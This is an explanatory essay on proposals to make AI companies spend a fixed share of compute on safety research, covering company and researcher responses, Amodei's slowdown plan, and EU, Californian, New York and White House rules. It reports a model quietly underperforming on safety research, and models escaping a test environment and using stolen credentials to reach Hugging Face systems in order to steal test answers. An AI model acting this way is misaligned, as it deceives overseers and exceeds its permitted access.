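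A quota also gives companies a reason to relabel ordinary work as safety. The forum post *Publicly disclosing compute expenditure daily as a safety regulation* concedes that companies might disguise what they spend, and proposes severe financial and criminal penalties for executives. Penalties should deter lies, but they do less to prevent generous labelling. Dean and Larsen point out that companies can misclassify work without meaning to deceive anyone.

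Doubtful cases are easier to handle under a cap on capability research than under a safety quota, because a regulator can count them all as capability work. If safety and capability research proved too hard to tell apart, Westover and Sheffield would consider dropping the cap's exemption for safety research. A regulator enforcing a quota can't do that, because some work has to count as safety. But a cap alone doesn't guarantee any safety research, since a company could use the freed compute to serve customers.

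Skilled people or good ideas may be scarcer than chips. If so, suddenly raising safety's share to a third would leave many chips running experiments of little value. Gan tests a version of this by assuming that nine-tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute. Under that assumption, more safety compute helps little, and slowing capability research becomes the better option because it still gives researchers time to think. The shortage may also ease. Parrack argues that as AI improves, more compute will mean more AIs doing research as well as more experiments. That would help safety only if people could trust the AIs' work, and someone would still have to choose the right questions.

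Companies also differ too much for one percentage to affect them equally. Suppose one company uses 80 of its 100 units of compute for customers and another uses 30. If each had to give safety a third of all its compute, the first would have to stop capability research and still take about 13 units from customers. The second could keep about 37 units for capability research. This undercuts Hinton's remark to BNN Bloomberg that a common rule would be equally difficult for all companies. A third of R&D compute would be fairer, as each company could keep two-thirds of its R&D compute for other work.

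The AI Futures Project defends uniform rules for a different reason. It argues that a government could use case-by-case judgements of risk to punish a company it disliked, and that a single percentage for all companies is harder to abuse.

The most basic objection is that spending compute doesn't guarantee any safety. A company could meet its quota with badly chosen experiments, and the AI doing the research may not try its best. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without saying so.

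The AI Futures Project would prefer to limit risk directly, for instance to about 1 per cent a month for each company, as estimated by outside assessors. Companies would then get credit only for measures that lowered the risk. But the estimates would rest on judgement, and companies would press the assessors to find their systems safe. The group also accepts that a monthly limit might not encourage research whose benefits come only in the long run, which is what Hinton mainly wants. A minimum share of compute could support that research, but the group would raise its own proposed minimum towards 25 per cent only once the early work seemed to be making AI safer without making it much more capable.

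## How companies, researchers and governments have responded

AI companies have rarely answered Hinton directly. OpenAI gave the clearest reply, in October 2024, after Hinton told the Nobel press conference that Sam Altman was less concerned with safety than with profits. According to ABC News' *AI is having its Nobel moment*, OpenAI said it was "proud of delivering the most capable and safest AI systems" and that these "safely serve hundreds of millions of people each week".

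OpenAI's statement defended the products it was selling at the time. Hinton was worried about systems that nobody had built yet, and a company can run a chatbot safely for hundreds of millions of people while doing little research on those systems. As reported, the statement gave no figure for safety compute, though press reports five months earlier had said that OpenAI was not keeping its 20 per cent pledge. Hinton does not seem to have named a fraction that day either, so OpenAI had no number to respond to.

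Google, Anthropic and Meta do not appear to have replied to Hinton's figure, and Google gave CBS News no figure of its own. In September 2026, though not in reply to Hinton, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI risks and informing the public about them. Five days later, Anthropic published its estimate that 6 per cent of its R&D compute went to safety research. Both statements can be true, because "efforts" includes staff time and public advocacy, which use almost no computing power.

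### Researchers for and against

Hinton's proposal has its clearest support among people who signed the same documents as he did. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, was the first author of the October 2023 paper that called for at least one-third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety. That same month, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, issued a statement calling on leading developers to commit at least a third of their AI R&D spending to safety, and on governments to fund academic and nonprofit safety research in at least the same proportion.

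Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao signed both documents, so the second adds less independent support than it appears to. Both also concern money rather than computing power. The Dialogues' September 2024 statement from Venice called for international funds for independent safety research, which would grow to a significant but unspecified fraction of the world's AI R&D spending.

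In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, with about $30 million in funding. That isn't enough to buy computing power on the scale of a frontier company. LawZero could therefore benefit a lot from Hinton's other request, that companies provide computing facilities for researchers, but not from a rule that made companies do more safety research internally.

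LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, rejects the premise of Hinton's call. In October 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that the idea of AI soon threatening humanity was "complete B.S.", though he was talking about the risk in general and not about how companies should divide their computing power. A post he wrote that May is more relevant because it responded to the resignation of Jan Leike, who had complained about a shortage of compute at OpenAI. LeCun wrote that researchers needed the beginnings of a design for a system smarter than a house cat before urgently working out how to control systems much smarter than people. He compared the problem to making long-haul passenger jets safe before anyone had invented the turbojet, and he expected AI to become safe as jets had, through decades of careful engineering.

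LeCun's argument about timing has weakened as AI has improved. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to get into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models were trying to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Researchers now have real failures of control to study, which they mostly lacked when LeCun wrote.

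Yann LeCun has long argued that language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence. If he is right, researchers would learn less from experiments on today's models about the systems Hinton fears, and some of the computing power Hinton wants spent on safety would go to studying the wrong kind of machine.

### Amodei's plan to slow down

Dario Amodei agrees with LeCun about the recent past. He writes that slowing AI made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. He compares studying the models of that period for signs of dangerous behaviour to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria", but thinks current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI can go wrong. This is close to Hinton's 2024 argument for experimenting on systems slightly less smart than people, though Hinton wanted companies to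 commit the compute two years earlier.

Amodei changed his mind for two reasons. The first was that since about the summer of 2026, AI had been doing much more of the work of building the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents could take over a large share of the computers on the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

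He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and its training methods. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances. Amodei accepted that this would need government support, including exemptions from competition law, according to Wood (2026), in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*.
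3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China, as far as they can verify them.

Amodei thinks companies could greatly reduce the risk if they had an extra year or two to work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) before AI reaches critical levels of capability. He also wants them to use that time to learn how to read models' inner workings and to tighten their own security.

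White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, supported the proposal. Altman said OpenAI would bring in embedded evaluators too. Hassabis called the direction correct but thought parts of the plan needed more work. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, backed independent evaluation but said companies also needed to "accelerate and spread the benefits of AI". A spokesman for China's foreign ministry accused American organisations of fearmongering.

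Agreeing to evaluators is a much smaller commitment for a company than agreeing to slow down, so this support is easy to overstate. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a July 2026 statement, "Pacing the Frontier", whose significance is also easy to overstate. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause", only the option of one. Experts told Nolan that no company can credibly slow down alone without falling behind less careful rivals, which is also why Hinton doubts that companies will set aside a third of their compute voluntarily.

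The money at stake makes any of this harder. About 40 per cent of the value of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Hinton called Amodei's warning sensible. Wood reports that he told ABC Radio National it would be foolish to build systems smarter than people before working out whether people could control them. In 2023 he had dismissed a pause as unrealistic and proposed more safety research instead, so he has moved towards wanting both. He was less convinced by Anthropic's argument for continuing, that China might otherwise get there first. In November he told Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that people were "not putting nearly enough effort" into learning to live with superintelligent AI.

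Unlike a slowdown, a fixed safety share would hardly delay capability research at a company whose compute is growing fast. Suppose a company gives safety 6 of its 100 units of R&D compute, and a new rule raises this to a third. Safety research would have more than five times as much compute as it would otherwise have had, and everything else would drop from 94 units to 67. But if the company's R&D compute doubles every six months, as Anthropic's total spending on compute did in the year to mid-2026, everything else would be back at 94 units in about three months.

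As with a cap on capability research, a company could obey a speed limit and still leave safety research at 6 per cent. Amodei recognises this problem and wants evaluators to confirm that companies take enough time to make their models safe. But the evaluators would be judging results, so a company could satisfy them without doing much of the long-term research Hinton wants. A government could also impose both rules, as the AI Futures Project suggests.

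In November, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation with five principles, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and give embedded evaluators access. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI from taking over the whole job of building its successors, and would pace frontier development in general. None of the five principles sets a minimum for safety research. Amodei still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable.

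### What laws and commitments require

As of early December 2026, the main AI laws in the European Union, California and New York do not appear to require companies to spend a set share of their compute or money on safety research. The White House accord of September 2026, as described in news reports, does not appear to require this either.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses compute mainly to decide which companies its strictest rules cover. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The developer must also record how much compute it used to train the model, but that figure doesn't show how much the company uses for safety work.

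The EU's code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, comes closer to what Hinton is asking for. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter commits them to giving the people responsible for managing systemic risk appropriate resources, including computing power. Teams that evaluate models must also have enough compute to run long tests and repeat them.

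A safety team that was repeatedly refused chips, as OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly was, might have grounds for complaint under these terms. But the word "appropriate" doesn't set a specific amount, and the code is about managing the risks of a company's own models, so a company could comply without funding basic research on controlling superintelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

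California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. It covers developers of models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, and most of its requirements apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, and they may not punish employees who raise concerns about such risks. The law does not set a minimum amount of safety work.

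SB 53 also set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that researchers could use. On the day of the prize, Hinton had similarly asked for computing facilities for young researchers, but he wanted companies to provide them. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects the way California implements SB 53 to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing to changes that brought it close to California's law. Like that law, it requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of compute to publish safety plans and report incidents. The act, which is due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

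The federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements. One is a framework for reviewing frontier models that followed an executive order of 2 June 2026. The government had not published it by 9 September, when a group of policy advocates wrote to President Trump asking him to release it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). While the framework was confidential, outsiders could not check whether it covered computing power for safety.

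The other is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that Trump and executives of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and use. An internal team should check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems. An independent external auditor should also assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board should oversee everyone involved.

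Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the accord came with no means of enforcement, though Trump called it "morally binding". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it a start. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks.

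In December the companies agreed to the following dates (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

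All of this will use some compute, since a company has to run its models to test and monitor them. But monitoring existing models is different from learning how to control much more capable ones, and a company could meet every deadline without giving its safety researchers more computing power. If the companies later agreed to reserve a share of their compute for safety, as Hinton wants, the auditors could check that they did so, because they would already have access to internal records. The accord doesn't give them that task now.
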